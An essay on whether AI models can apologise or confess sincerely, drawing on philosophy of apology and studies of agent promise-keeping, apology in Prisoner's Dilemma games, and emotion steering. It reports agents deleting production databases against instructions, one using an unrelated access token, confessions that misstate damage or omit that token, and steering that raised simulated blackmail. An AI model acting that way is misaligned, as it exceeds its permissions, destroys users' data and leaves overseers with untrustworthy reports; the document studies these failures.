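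According to Helmreich, someone who apologises tries to make amends while acknowledging that his efforts fall short of what he owes. He owed it to the victim not to wrong her, and nothing he does now can fully make up for that, so he asks her to accept his efforts anyway. Helmreich compares him to someone who damages a priceless heirloom, pays what he can, and asks the owner to forgive the rest of the debt.

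Helmreich calls this attitude a stance and defines it by three conditions. The person accepts a claim about what is to be valued or how someone is to be treated, is disposed to act on that claim, and has this disposition because of the claim. In an apology, the claim is that the victim should not have been wronged and is owed more than the offender can repay. The offender takes the stance by expressing it to the victim, which also gives her a right to hold him to it. If Albie later boasts about having taken the book, Annie can object that he apologised. She could not make that objection if he had only made a private resolution.

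Helmreich's account explains how a deathbed apology can be sincere. A son who apologises to his dying father commits himself to treating him accordingly for as long as they have together. The son is sincere if he would do so even if his father unexpectedly recovered. Helmreich also expects someone who takes this stance to be inclined not to repeat the offence. Reform is therefore evidence that the person meant the apology, but an apology can be sincere without any opportunity to reform.

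The account has an advantage for judging machines, since what a system would do is easier to investigate than what it feels. But accepting a claim is a demanding condition, because Helmreich requires the person both to judge the claim true and to value what it treats as valuable. Models may meet this condition no better than they meet Smith's requirement of sharing a principle.

An unpayable debt also seems excessive for many of the things chatbots apologise for, such as getting a date wrong. Helmreich discusses similar cases, such as calling someone by the wrong name at a party, and allows that some wrongs may be too slight to require any response. For many chatbot errors, people are probably owed only a correction.

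### Taking the stance within one conversation

Tuesday's instance has the log and Maya's complaint in its context window. If it has taken the stance towards her, that should affect the rest of the session. It would let her be angry without trying to hurry her back to work. If it recovered forty of fifty invoices, it would not present the problem as solved. It would ask before deleting anything else. If it forgot and Maya said "I thought you apologised", it would treat this as a fair complaint. Current models can do all of this at least some of the time. The apology may help, because its words remain in the context window and can influence every later reply.

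Researchers can test what an instance would do if its conversation continued, though nobody can test what the dying man would have done if he had recovered. They could copy the conversation just after the apology and continue it in a hundred ways. In some copies, Maya would give the agent another clean-up job. In others, she would tell it to hurry, or give it an unrelated task before asking it to free up space. If the agent asked before deleting in nearly all of them, it would have the disposition that Helmreich requires. If it deleted protected files in a third of them, the apology would fail his test for sincerity, even if the original conversation had ended politely a minute later.

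Even a good result wouldn't show why the agent asks before deleting. It might only have become more cautious after a conversation full of complaints. Maya could test this by releasing it from part of the promise, telling it that it may now delete old drafts without asking. If the agent was asking because of its promise to her, it should stop asking about drafts but continue to ask about invoices. If it had merely become cautious, it would probably keep asking about both.

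*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested something close to this in simulated workplace chats, where an agent promises a colleague to do something once a condition is met. Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged a cancellation from the person it had made the promise to, then carried out the promise anyway. Without a written policy on who could cancel, it did this after 69% of direct cancellations. GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but without the policy it dropped its promise in 83% of runs when another colleague directly told it to. If anyone in the office could cancel an agent's promise, the person it was made to would not have much of a claim on the agent.

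Some models failed to keep promises that nobody had cancelled. Without the policy, this happened in 64% of runs with Llama 3.1 8B, 36% with GPT-6 Luna and 31% with Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the reason was that one task left out the text the agent was supposed to post, so some models sensibly asked for it. Still, models can evidently fail to keep a promise within a single conversation, where memory between sessions isn't a factor.

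So a model could probably take something like Helmreich's stance within one conversation, leaving aside the doubt about whether it values anything. On Helmreich's account, the commitment applies if and when the two parties interact, so it stays conditional for strangers who never meet again. But Maya may well use the agent again the next morning, and without a record of the apology, the new instance would treat her as if nothing had happened. By Helmreich's reasoning, it would be acting as though the deletion was acceptable.

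### What could outlast the conversation

People often rely on outside help to keep their commitments. Someone who apologises for forgetting a friend's birthday may put the date in a calendar, and the friend would probably take this as a sign that the apology was sincere. A model's need for outside help therefore does not by itself show that it cannot commit itself to acting differently. But whose commitment it is depends largely on who provides the help and who can take it away.

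**Stored memory.** The agent could write "always ask Maya before deleting files" in its notes, which the software would load into later sessions. This comes closest to being the agent's own commitment, because the agent writes the note while apologising and the same persona later reads it. *Empty Commitments* calls a promise "anchored" if the agent makes the tool call needed to keep it. When the small models had a memory tool, they failed to make the call for 8.6% of the promises that needed one.

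An anchored promise can still fail. The note may be too vague, a later instance may ignore it, or Maya or the company may delete it. But some evidence suggests that such notes help. In the study of workplace promises, models kept a ledger of what they had promised and to whom. This stopped four of the five models tested from carrying out promises after the right person had released them. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with a written policy alone and 83% when it also kept the ledger. These results come from single long conversations, but a file of notes could serve the same purpose across several.

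**Written instructions.** Maya could add the rule to the agent's standing instructions, or the company could add it for all users. Such rules can have a large effect. The one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised the share of cases handled correctly from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 50% to 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But if Maya writes the rule, she is protecting herself, and the agent has not committed itself to anything. The agent would contribute more if it suggested the rule and asked her to add it, as the forgetful driver might hand over his own keys. If the company writes the rule, the commitment is the company's, and the company could remove the rule in the next update without telling her.

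**Repairing the damage.** If the agent restores the invoices from a backup, they stay restored whether or not any later instance remembers the incident. A system without memory can therefore repair harm more easily than it can reform. The agent can make this repair itself, but anything that costs money would depend on the company. Repairing the damage doesn't commit the agent to acting differently in the future, though. An agent that repeatedly deleted Maya's files and then recovered them would be treating her as Albie treats Annie when he takes her book and pays for it.

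**Retraining.** The developer could use failures like Monday's to train the next version to respect users' limits. Of the four, only retraining changes the tendency itself, and it would also protect users who never complained. The agent cannot make the decision to retrain. If it promised Maya that the developer would fix the problem, *Empty Commitments* would class the promise as an "agentive failure", because the agent could not commit the developer to act. With a tool for filing reports, it could at least notify the developer and tell Maya it had done so.

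The developer therefore has to make the commitment to retrain, and a company may be able to do so sincerely. Helmreich argues in an earlier dissertation, *More than Words* (2013), that companies and countries can apologise sincerely because sincerity depends more on commitments and dispositions to act than on emotions. A developer that admitted the fault, paid for the retraining and published how often the new version still deleted protected files would resemble Smith's reforming hospital.

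It is less clear that the model would have reformed. If the new version is different enough to count as another mind, the developer has replaced the model with a better-behaved one, which is more like a shop replacing a careless assistant than like the assistant learning to be careful. Maya may not mind the difference, as long as her files are safe.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma study

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, November 2026) tested what models do after they apologise. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the standard version, each player got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got none and the cooperator got 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if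 both defect than if both cooperate. Two further versions changed the penalties but kept this structure.

Each of four models (Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) played against a copy of itself. The researchers told the two players how the previous round had gone. Each player decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse, politeness and repairing trust. The players then saw each other's messages and made one more move.

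That move came from a separate prompt, which described the round and the apologies again. The player making the move therefore had only a record of its apology, as Wednesday's instance would have only a record of Tuesday's. In 480 of the 8,640 games, players had information about only the latest round. In 7,680, they also had a record of how the previous round had gone and who had apologised then. In the other 480, players could offer compensation.

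GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had supposedly defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. In the games with a longer history, they were 95 and 97 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting the other player than after being exploited. For Claude the difference was only 14 points. Mistral was 11 points more likely to apologise after being exploited. Claude also sometimes apologised after both players had cooperated, though only in one version of the game.

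After exploiting the other player, Claude apologised in about 70% of games if both players had apologised the time before, but in 23% if only Claude had.

The table shows the percentage of the time each player cooperated on the move after the first player apologised, pooling games with and without a longer history.

| Model | Apologiser, after exploiting the other | Other player | Apologiser, after both defected | Other player |
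|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 49 | 50 |

After exploiting the other player, Claude cooperated in 73% of the games in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it did not. Its apology was therefore a fairly useful sign of what it would do next.

For Mistral, the pattern was reversed after both players had defected. It cooperated in 49% of games when it had apologised and 94% when it had not. In the same situation, Claude cooperated in 79% of games with an apology and 51% without one. Someone who received such an apology would therefore need to know which model wrote it before drawing any conclusion from it.

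Even for Claude, an apology predicted more cooperation only when Claude itself had defected. When the other player had exploited it, Claude cooperated in 48% of the games in which it apologised and 68% of those in which it did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated most reliably, but they apologised so often after defecting that there were almost no games without an apology for comparison. They might have cooperated just as often without apologising.

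The reasons the models chose were also hard to interpret. In games with a longer history, when a model had exploited the other player and chose repairing trust as its reason, both players went on to cooperate in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's.

In the compensation games, a player that apologised could take over some of the other player's penalty points. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged apologies to be more sincere when they required a sacrifice. After exploiting the other player, Mistral took over points in all 30 games, GPT-5.5 in 29, Claude in 14 and Gemini in 8. GPT-5.5 and Gemini always cooperated after doing so, but Claude cooperated in only 36% of games and Mistral in 60%, even though Mistral's apologies would look the most sincere if judged by its willingness to take over points. Claude and the other player both cooperated in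 3 of the 14 games with compensation and 9 of the 16 without.

These numbers are small, and giving up the points was hardly a sacrifice, since the game ended after the next move and the points had no other use. But the results fit Helmreich's claim that compensation alone doesn't show how the offender regards the victim.

The study provides only limited evidence about commitment. The models had not chosen the defections they apologised for. Instead, the prompt told a player that it had chosen to defect, so a model that apologised may only have been going along with the story. The study also covered only one later move, which is far too little to show the lasting reform that Smith asks for.

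Some messages misdescribed the choices. Option A meant defecting and Option B meant cooperating, but in one game Claude proposed that both players "cooperate with OptionA", and both then chose it. After being exploited in the compensation games, Mistral recommended Option A in all 30 explanations and chose it every time. A player that mistakes A for the cooperative choice and then picks it has kept its word but misunderstood the game. Other cases are harder to explain this way. In one, Claude apologised, proposed that both players choose Option B, and then chose Option A.

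Finally, these associations do not show that apologising caused cooperation. The experiment did not control when the models apologised, so the games with apologies may have differed from the others in ways that also affected cooperation. For example, Claude apologised more often when both players had apologised before, and that history could itself have made it more likely to cooperate. If an apology is sincere, both it and the better behaviour should come from the same change of attitude. But a friendly history in the prompt could produce the same pattern without any such change.

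Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the history fixed and adding an apology to the record in a random half of the games. If a model cooperated more often after an apology that it had not written, the record would be influencing its behaviour. That would suggest that notes might help bind later instances, but it would not show that the model had meant the apology.

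## Does a sincere apology need remorse, and do models have any?

Maya's agent could keep every promise it made to her without being sorry. Two of Smith's twelve elements concern being sorry: categorical regret, which is a wish, and fitting emotion, which is a feeling. If the agent wrote "I feel terrible about your invoices", it would be claiming the feeling as well as the wish.

Courts care a good deal about remorse. The lecture slides *When sorry is the hardest game to play* cite research on sentencing in which genuine remorse was the most common mitigating factor for every type of offence except robbery and sexual offences. They also mention a Rhode Island case in which the judges detected "no salt in the offender's tears". Their first objection to AI apologies is the "missing emotional state". If a sincere apology requires felt remorse, a system that feels nothing cannot give one, however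 good the wording.

### Regret without a pang

Searle's sincerity condition requires regret, but it does not settle whether the speaker must feel it while apologizing. Helmreich illustrates the view that he must by comparing a state of mind to a lit room in a house. Reporting the state is like passing a note under the door to say which room is lit, while expressing it is like opening the shades and letting the light out. Crying with a mourner seems to do something that telling her "I feel bad" does not, and an apology might work the same way.

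Helmreich objects that apologies have to be timely, so they can't require a feeling at the moment of apologising. Suppose a man realises he has wronged someone and waits outside the victim's office to apologise. When the victim comes out, the man is fully convinced that he did wrong and owes an apology, but he notices that he isn't feeling anything in particular. If an apology had to display a current feeling, he should let the victim walk past and wait until he felt something. That can't be right, because nobody can have a duty to feel something during the few seconds when the other person happens to be there.

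Regret can also be a settled judgment. The man believes he did wrong and wishes he had acted otherwise, whatever he feels outside the office. Helmreich thinks that expressing this judgment would only state a belief, and Jack told Jill all the right beliefs without apologising. But this objection is about what makes words an apology. Once the man has apologised, settled regret may still be all the regret he needs to be sincere.

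The argument from timeliness shows that someone can apologise sincerely without feeling a pang as he speaks, but not that he could do so without ever feeling anything. A defender of felt remorse can say that the man outside the office lay awake the night before, or that he will feel awful when he sees the victim's face. Smith's requirement of fitting emotion also allows for calm moments. The harder case is a person who regrets what he did but never feels anything about it.

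Helmreich doubts that people can take an apologetic stance without feeling anything. If someone accepts that he owes the victim something he can no longer give, he wants what he cannot have, and people do not take that calmly. Helmreich compares the reaction to a bowler's body twisting as the ball rolls into the gutter. He considers the feeling a symptom of the apologetic stance, and he calls tears without any grasp of why one owes an apology only "a momentary fit". In a footnote he allows that countries and corporations could be different. A language model could be different too. If Anna felt nothing, Ben could reasonably conclude that she did not care, because in people caring normally comes with feelings. Nobody knows whether it would in a model.

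However, thinking that the act was wrong is not enough. Bovens (2021), in *Reconciliation*, discusses Zinedine Zidane, the footballer who head-butted an opponent, Marco Materazzi, in the 2006 World Cup final. Zidane called it "an inexcusable action" and apologised to fans and educators, but said he had no regrets, because regretting it would be like admitting that Materazzi had been right to provoke him. Bovens finds it questionable whether this was a genuine apology. Moral regret requires both the judgment that the act was wrong and the wish to have acted otherwise. Zidane may have had plenty of feelings about the incident, but he lacked that wish.

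Whether moral regret is enough without any feeling probably depends on how grave the wrong is. Bovens points out that we expect shame from someone who apologises for rape or murder, but not from someone who lost his temper or forgot his chores, and that apologies for small things are no less genuine. If Anna regretted taking the bicycle sincerely but calmly, Ben would have little to complain about, but if she regretted injuring his child just as calmly, he would rightly think something was missing. Most of the wrongs assistants apologise for are closer in seriousness to taking the bicycle, though Grok's image of the two girls was more serious.

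### An apology that costs something

Bovens asks for more than settled regret. He thinks a genuine apology typically expresses both remorse and sympathy for the victim, and he treats a willingness to make amends as a proxy for them. A remorseful person wishes he could do things over, and making amends is the next best thing. The proxy can mislead, because people also make amends grudgingly or to win back business. When Volkswagen and other German companies offered compensation in the late 1990s for slave labour during the Second World War, critics called the sums ridiculously low and the motive political expediency.

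Bovens holds that amends can repair the harm or convey respect. A payment can repair harm whatever it costs the offender, but making a sacrifice for the victim can itself show her that she deserves respect. He cites Kant's example of a wealthy offender who must kiss a poorer man's hand as well as apologise to him. The offender lowers himself to make up for having treated the victim with too little respect, and he gives the victim the power to refuse.

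Helmreich criticises an earlier version of this view with the example of a teacher who asks an admiring student to be tough on her manuscript. The student promises, but when he finds an obvious error, he assumes she meant it. He has wronged her by being too deferential, and deferring more would not put this right. Chatbots are often in the student's position. If an assistant has misled Maya by agreeing with everything she said, a grovelling apology defers to her even more.

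If a sincere apology requires a sacrifice, it is also unclear what a model could sacrifice. A longer apology uses more computing, but the company pays for that. A loss is a sacrifice only if it is bad for the speaker, so whether a model can meet this requirement depends on whether anything is good or bad for it.

### Looking for emotions inside a model

Researchers look for emotions by comparing a model's internal activity on different texts. They average the activity over texts that involve an emotion and subtract the average over other texts, which gives a direction, v, in the model's activity. To test whether v has any effect, they add it while the model is running, changing the activity from h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. They call this steering.

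Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, steered a small Llama model towards anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. Their prompts described everyday events without using emotional words or asking for any emotion. Steering produced the intended emotion in 91% of replies, and adjusting the specific components they had identified produced it in 99.65%. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three human raters judged texts steered towards joy or anger, and their ratings of the two groups did not overlap.

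An emotional tone is therefore easy to produce. With the right direction, one could presumably make Maya's agent sound heartbroken about a backup that had succeeded. Wang and colleagues did not look for guilt or remorse, which are harder to study because they depend on who did what to whom.

A 2026 study by Sofroniew and others at Anthropic covered 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers recorded the model's activity as it read short stories about characters with each emotion, and used the recordings to find a direction in that activity for each one. The main dimension along which these directions differed correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (0.81). When the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, raising it from safe to dangerous, the model's activity shifted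 along this dimension, though they had not steered the model or asked how it felt.

Steering also changed what the model did. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%. Steering the other way reduced it to 0%. Williams notes that steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect did not simply depend on how unpleasant the emotion was.

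Two of the findings don't fit remorse well. The first is that the model had different directions for the emotions of whoever was speaking and those of the other party, but used the same ones for itself, the user and characters in stories. Remorse is about one's own actions. If the same state is active when Maya's agent reads a novel about a guilty man, it may be closer to understanding guilt than to having it. The second is that the later stages of training made directions such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active, and "playful" and "spiteful" less active, in roughly the same way across all kinds of scenario. A rueful tone in an apology may therefore come from how the company trained the persona, and have little to do with what the agent did.

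Han and colleagues, whose work Williams also reviews, found something that looks more like regret. They trained a small Qwen model with rewards to navigate a text maze, and extracted the directions in its activations that separated good endings from bad ones. The same directions tracked success and failure on unrelated maths problems. Steering towards failure made the model express self-doubt, interrupt its reasoning and lose confidence in its answers. However, Han and colleagues interpret the signal as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, which is closer to regretting a bad outcome than to moral regret. Maya's agent had the goal of freeing up space, and deleting the invoices on Monday achieved it, so a signal of this kind might have registered the deletion as a success.

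### Whether bad states matter to the model

One test of whether a model has any stake in its internal states is whether it acts on them. Ren and colleagues gave models a function for ending a conversation. Models were more likely to use it in the kinds of conversation they tended to rate as making them less happy, though this pattern was much clearer in some models than in others. Another explanation, suggested by Williams, is that models learn which topics are inappropriate, and this could affect both their ratings and their decisions to leave. Under either explanation, leaving the conversation is not what one hopes a remorseful offender will do.

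Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran a more careful test. Without steering, a model wrote passages about visiting two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers then fed the passages back through the model, steering it towards a pleasant or unpleasant state only while it processed the passages about one of the zones. They then switched the steering off and asked it to choose a zone. The words in the context window were the same in every condition, and only the stored results of the earlier processing differed. In five of the seven models tested, the choice still shifted towards or away from the steered zone, depending on how pleasant and how strong the steering was.

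They also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to apply or remove an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It regularly removed unpleasant adjustments, more often when they were stronger, but did not seek out pleasant ones.

This is good evidence that unpleasant states can influence what a model does without appearing in its words. But the effect on the choice of zone was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and it extended to predictions about a third person who had been to neither zone. The model seems to have marked the zone as bad rather than remembered feeling bad there. Removing an unpleasant state is also a poor substitute for remorse. If Anna took a pill to stop feeling guilty, it would do nothing for Ben, and he might well resent it.

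### Can a model tell what state it is in?

"I feel terrible" is also a report, so a model could be wrong about it even if it had feelings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models notice changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey told a model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the direction representing a word such as "dust" to its internal activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had detected a thought before it mentioned the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own output.

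Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that was among the best in the experiment, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most effective settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. So the model had some limited access to its own states. In some replies it also claimed to be having an emotional response to the injected thought. These claims are the part of its replies most like "I feel terrible", and the experiment could not check them.

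In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested a painful state directly, using three older open models and a direction that other researchers had extracted from descriptions of pain. When Ferrara steered Llama 3.1 8B along this direction and had it complete "I feel:", it wrote words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless" rather than writing about pain. Such words appeared in none of the completions without steering, and in 3, 9 and then 10 out of 10 as the steering strength increased. Some appeared only in lists that the model made up, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy", so these counts overstate the evidence of self-reproach.

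Ferrara also asked the models whether anything had changed. In 2,880 steered trials, Qwen2.5-32B never named the pain. Yet the information was present in the models' internal activity just before they answered, where a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After a little training on reporting such states, models that had never named the pain identified it in every test.

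The same state also affected behaviour. When Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under sadness. Remorse should make an offender less willing to do harm, but a model that wrote "guilty" and "ashamed" because of a state like this could be more dangerous to Maya's files than one that expressed no guilt or shame.

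### Imitation

On the sceptical reading, models have learned how remorseful people write and can reproduce it without feeling anything. Their training text contains a vast number of apologies, and Anthropic's researchers found that the same emotion directions were active when Claude was asked to play a sad character and when it expressed sadness as itself. An actor also has to keep track of a character's guilt but doesn't feel guilty after the performance.

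Goldenberg and Gross also point out that in people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and guilt motivates repair. These changes are part of the emotion and last for a while across many mental processes. Goldenberg and Gross think a model's emotion directions affect its output only as any other feature of the context does, because each pass through the network has the same fixed structure. They conclude that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, which "falls short of functional emotion".

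This last step is too quick, because although a model's network stays the same from one word to the next, the text and the model's internal states affect which earlier words it draws on. The wiring of a person's brain doesn't change much in a moment of fear either. Williams points out that none of the three studies under review tested whether the supposed emotions bias a model's attention, memory or judgment. The claim that they don't is therefore untested too. The finding that a model uses the same directions for everyone is better support for the sceptics.

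### Functional remorse

A functionalist defines remorse largely by what it does. It keeps the wrong in mind, makes the offender reluctant to repeat it and pushes him to repair the damage. Goldenberg and Gross accept that it does not matter what the system is made of, and give the example of a threatened group whose members together show something like fear. If a state in Maya's agent did these things, it would count as functional remorse whether or not it felt like anything.

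The steering experiments support this view because they show that emotion-like states cause behaviour rather than merely accompany it. Berg and Kaiser's results are particularly helpful because emotional words in the text cannot explain them. They also found that hidden states had almost no effect on choice in a model trained only to predict text. The effect emerged mainly in a later stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. This suggests that training connects good and bad states to the pursuit of goals, as one would expect if the states had a function.

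None of this evidence is specifically about remorse, but researchers could look for it. They could give Maya's agent logs in which it broke an instruction and matching logs in which another agent did, then look for a direction that separates the two. If that direction represents remorse, steering along it should make the agent search for a backup and be more careful with protected files, not just make its language gloomier. The state should also be stronger for lost invoices than for a lost shopping list, and it should fade when the agent recovers the files, not when Maya merely cheers up.

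### Suspended judgment

Williams concludes that whether models have functional pleasure and displeasure is "wide open". The evidence neither establishes such states nor rules them out, because the same results could reflect preferences, beliefs about emotions or role play. Even if researchers found a state with the whole function of remorse, they would still not know whether the model experienced anything. Berg and Kaiser do not settle this either.

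To judge whether a person feels remorse, we rely on what they tell us and on the fact that they are built like us. A model is built very differently, and training can change what it says about its feelings without changing its underlying state. In one test, Ferrara used Qwen2.5-7B with an add-on that other researchers had trained to remove the stock denial that an AI has feelings. With the add-on, the model reported a pattern "with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, including trials in which Ferrara had injected nothing. Without it, the model never gave that answer. Both the denial and its replacement revealed little about the model's state, so "I feel terrible" and "as an AI, I feel nothing" are both weak evidence of what a model feels.

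Suspending judgment about whether models feel anything is different from thinking that they probably feel a little. People who suspend judgment can still study the parts of regret that do not depend on conscious experience.

### What follows for sincerity

The table compares four accounts of what a sincere apology requires with the three readings of the evidence.

| A sincere apology requires | Models only imitate emotion | Models have functional remorse | Judgment suspended |
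|---|---|---|---|
| Felt remorse | Not possible | Possible only if the model also feels it | Unknown, so a model has no basis for claiming it |
| Moral regret as a settled judgment | Possible, if the judgment and the wish are not imitation too | Possible, and remorse would be further evidence | Possible, and researchers can test for it |
| Helmreich's stance | Possible only if a model can value something without feeling | Possible, if the state governs how the model treats the victim | Possible, unless valuing requires feeling |
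| A cost to the speaker | Not possible, if nothing is bad for the model | Possible, if the model would otherwise avoid the loss | Unknown |

Moral regret is the most promising of these for a model, because even someone who doubts that models have emotions can accept that a model could have it. A system could feel nothing and still judge that it should not have deleted the invoices. Earlier experiments on rewording give reason to doubt that current models hold such judgments consistently, but that problem is separate from a lack of feeling.

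There is also some evidence about the wish to have acted differently. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that tracked which tasks the model preferred. Steering along this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. The method had no such effect in a larger Qwen model, and removing the direction from Gemma hardly changed its ordinary choices, so the direction was at most part of what produced them. These preferences were also about what to do next, and wishing it had acted differently would require the model to apply a preference to its own past conduct.

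If the agent told Maya that it would rather have kept the invoices, she would want to know whether those words came from the preference that guides its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a method that might help. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, and separately asked it what those preferences were. Early in training, its choices already followed the hidden preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, the correlation between its reports and its choices rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report the preferences.

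They then measured how far choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the network. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for those that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. The comparison didn't require anyone to read the reports. The models were describing fictional characters' tastes in things like washing machines, which is very different from regretting a wrong. But a similar comparison could show whether the agent's statement "I would rather have kept them" and its actual choices about files have a common source.

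On present evidence, Maya's agent would do better to write "I should not have deleted your invoices, and I would not do it now" than "I feel terrible". Researchers can check the judgment and the preference behind the first sentence, and a sincere apology for lost invoices may need nothing more. For a wrong as serious as the image of the two girls, settled regret would seem inadequate even from a person, and the victims have good reason to want an apology from people at the company who can feel remorse.

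## What would make a model's confession sincere?

If Maya's agent wrote only "I deleted your invoices after you told me not to", it would have confessed without expressing regret or promising to do better. A confession can be true or false, so it has to be accurate as well as meant.

A confession is sincere if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true, and models can produce all four combinations.

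### Four combinations of truth and sincerity

Alice's agent probably gave a true and sincere confession. Its account of its false claim matched the record and its own earlier reasoning. Leaving the claim in the channel would spoil an apology, but it doesn't count against the confession.

A true confession can be insincere. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, a user objects, and the model replies that it made a mistake while internally still treating its year as correct. Pandey found that models can register a statement as wrong and agree with it anyway. The model in this example would be doing the same, except that the user's objection, which it registers as wrong, is right. Such confessions may be common, but users have little reason to notice them because the confession is true.

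The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest how a confession could be false but sincere. If researchers added a model's internal marker for its own words to a user's insult, the model might confess to having written it. The confession would come from the same state the model normally uses to recognize its own messages, so it would be about the closest thing to an honest mistake that the evidence on models suggests.

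The model that admitted an error about the Berlin Wall and then gave 1989 again was probably both wrong and insincere.

A user who sees only the reply can't tell these cases apart. The log usually shows whether a confession is true, but checking whether it is sincere requires rerunning the conversation or looking inside the model. Longer confessions also often mix true and false sentences.

### Two agents that destroyed data

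In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had run commands without permission and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and added, "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

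The agent's main admission was true, as Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted the data. But the agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The agent's reference to "months of work" is also doubtful. SaaStr puts the whole project at nine days, although some of the data may have taken longer to collect.

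Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes a similar case from April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage their bookings. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

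Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without checking whether the volume was shared or reading Railway's documentation, and that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given."

Much of this agrees with Crane's account and with Railway's. The agent called the deletion of a volume irreversible, but *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data. The mistake was understandable, because the command took effect at once and customers could not undo it. The agent also cited a rule against destructive "git" commands, which change the recorded history of a program's code. It had not run a git command, so it had not broken the rule as written. But it argued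 that deleting a database was far worse than the rule's examples, which is a fair reading of the rule's purpose.

The more serious fault is that the agent did not mention the token in its confession. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the account because Railway's set-up process made the broadest kind of token the easiest to choose. The agent had used a permission that nobody had given it for this task. If a new employee borrowed a colleague's keys to get into a locked room and broke something there, we would expect the confession to mention the keys.

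Both agents were therefore right about the main event and unreliable about the rest. Not all of their errors made them look better. The Replit agent confessed to more damage than it had done, and Lemkin could have lost his data by believing it. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

### What the agent did and why

A confession often includes an explanation as well as an admission. In *Confession and Double Thoughts* (1992), the novelist J. M. Coetzee finds both in Augustine's autobiography, where Augustine confesses to having stolen pears as a boy. Augustine knew about the theft, but in Coetzee's reading, his need to confess came from a truth about himself that lay behind the theft and that he was still trying to find out.

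A coding agent can accurately list the commands it ran by reading its log. Anyone else with the log could do the same, so the list shows little about how the agent sees itself. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An agent can make an admission like "I broke something" based entirely on the missing files.

The second part is much harder. Tom's Hardware quotes the Replit agent as having written that it "panicked instead of thinking", and according to Fortune the panic was a response to empty database queries. A log could record the empty queries and the deletion that followed, but not panic. The claim might still be true in some functional sense, since strengthening a "desperate" state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behavior. But nobody appears to have examined the agent's internal activity at the time, and experiments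 on introspection give little reason to trust a model's later description of such a state. The simplest explanation is that the agent wrote what a person would write in its position, since people who do something disastrous in a hurry often say they panicked.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model responded, "Sorry, typo". *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent that blamed its "own carelessness". The first explanation is easier to check, because a typing error would be visible in the command. Carelessness is a judgement about how the agent worked, so checking it would require knowing what the agent considered and what it ignored.

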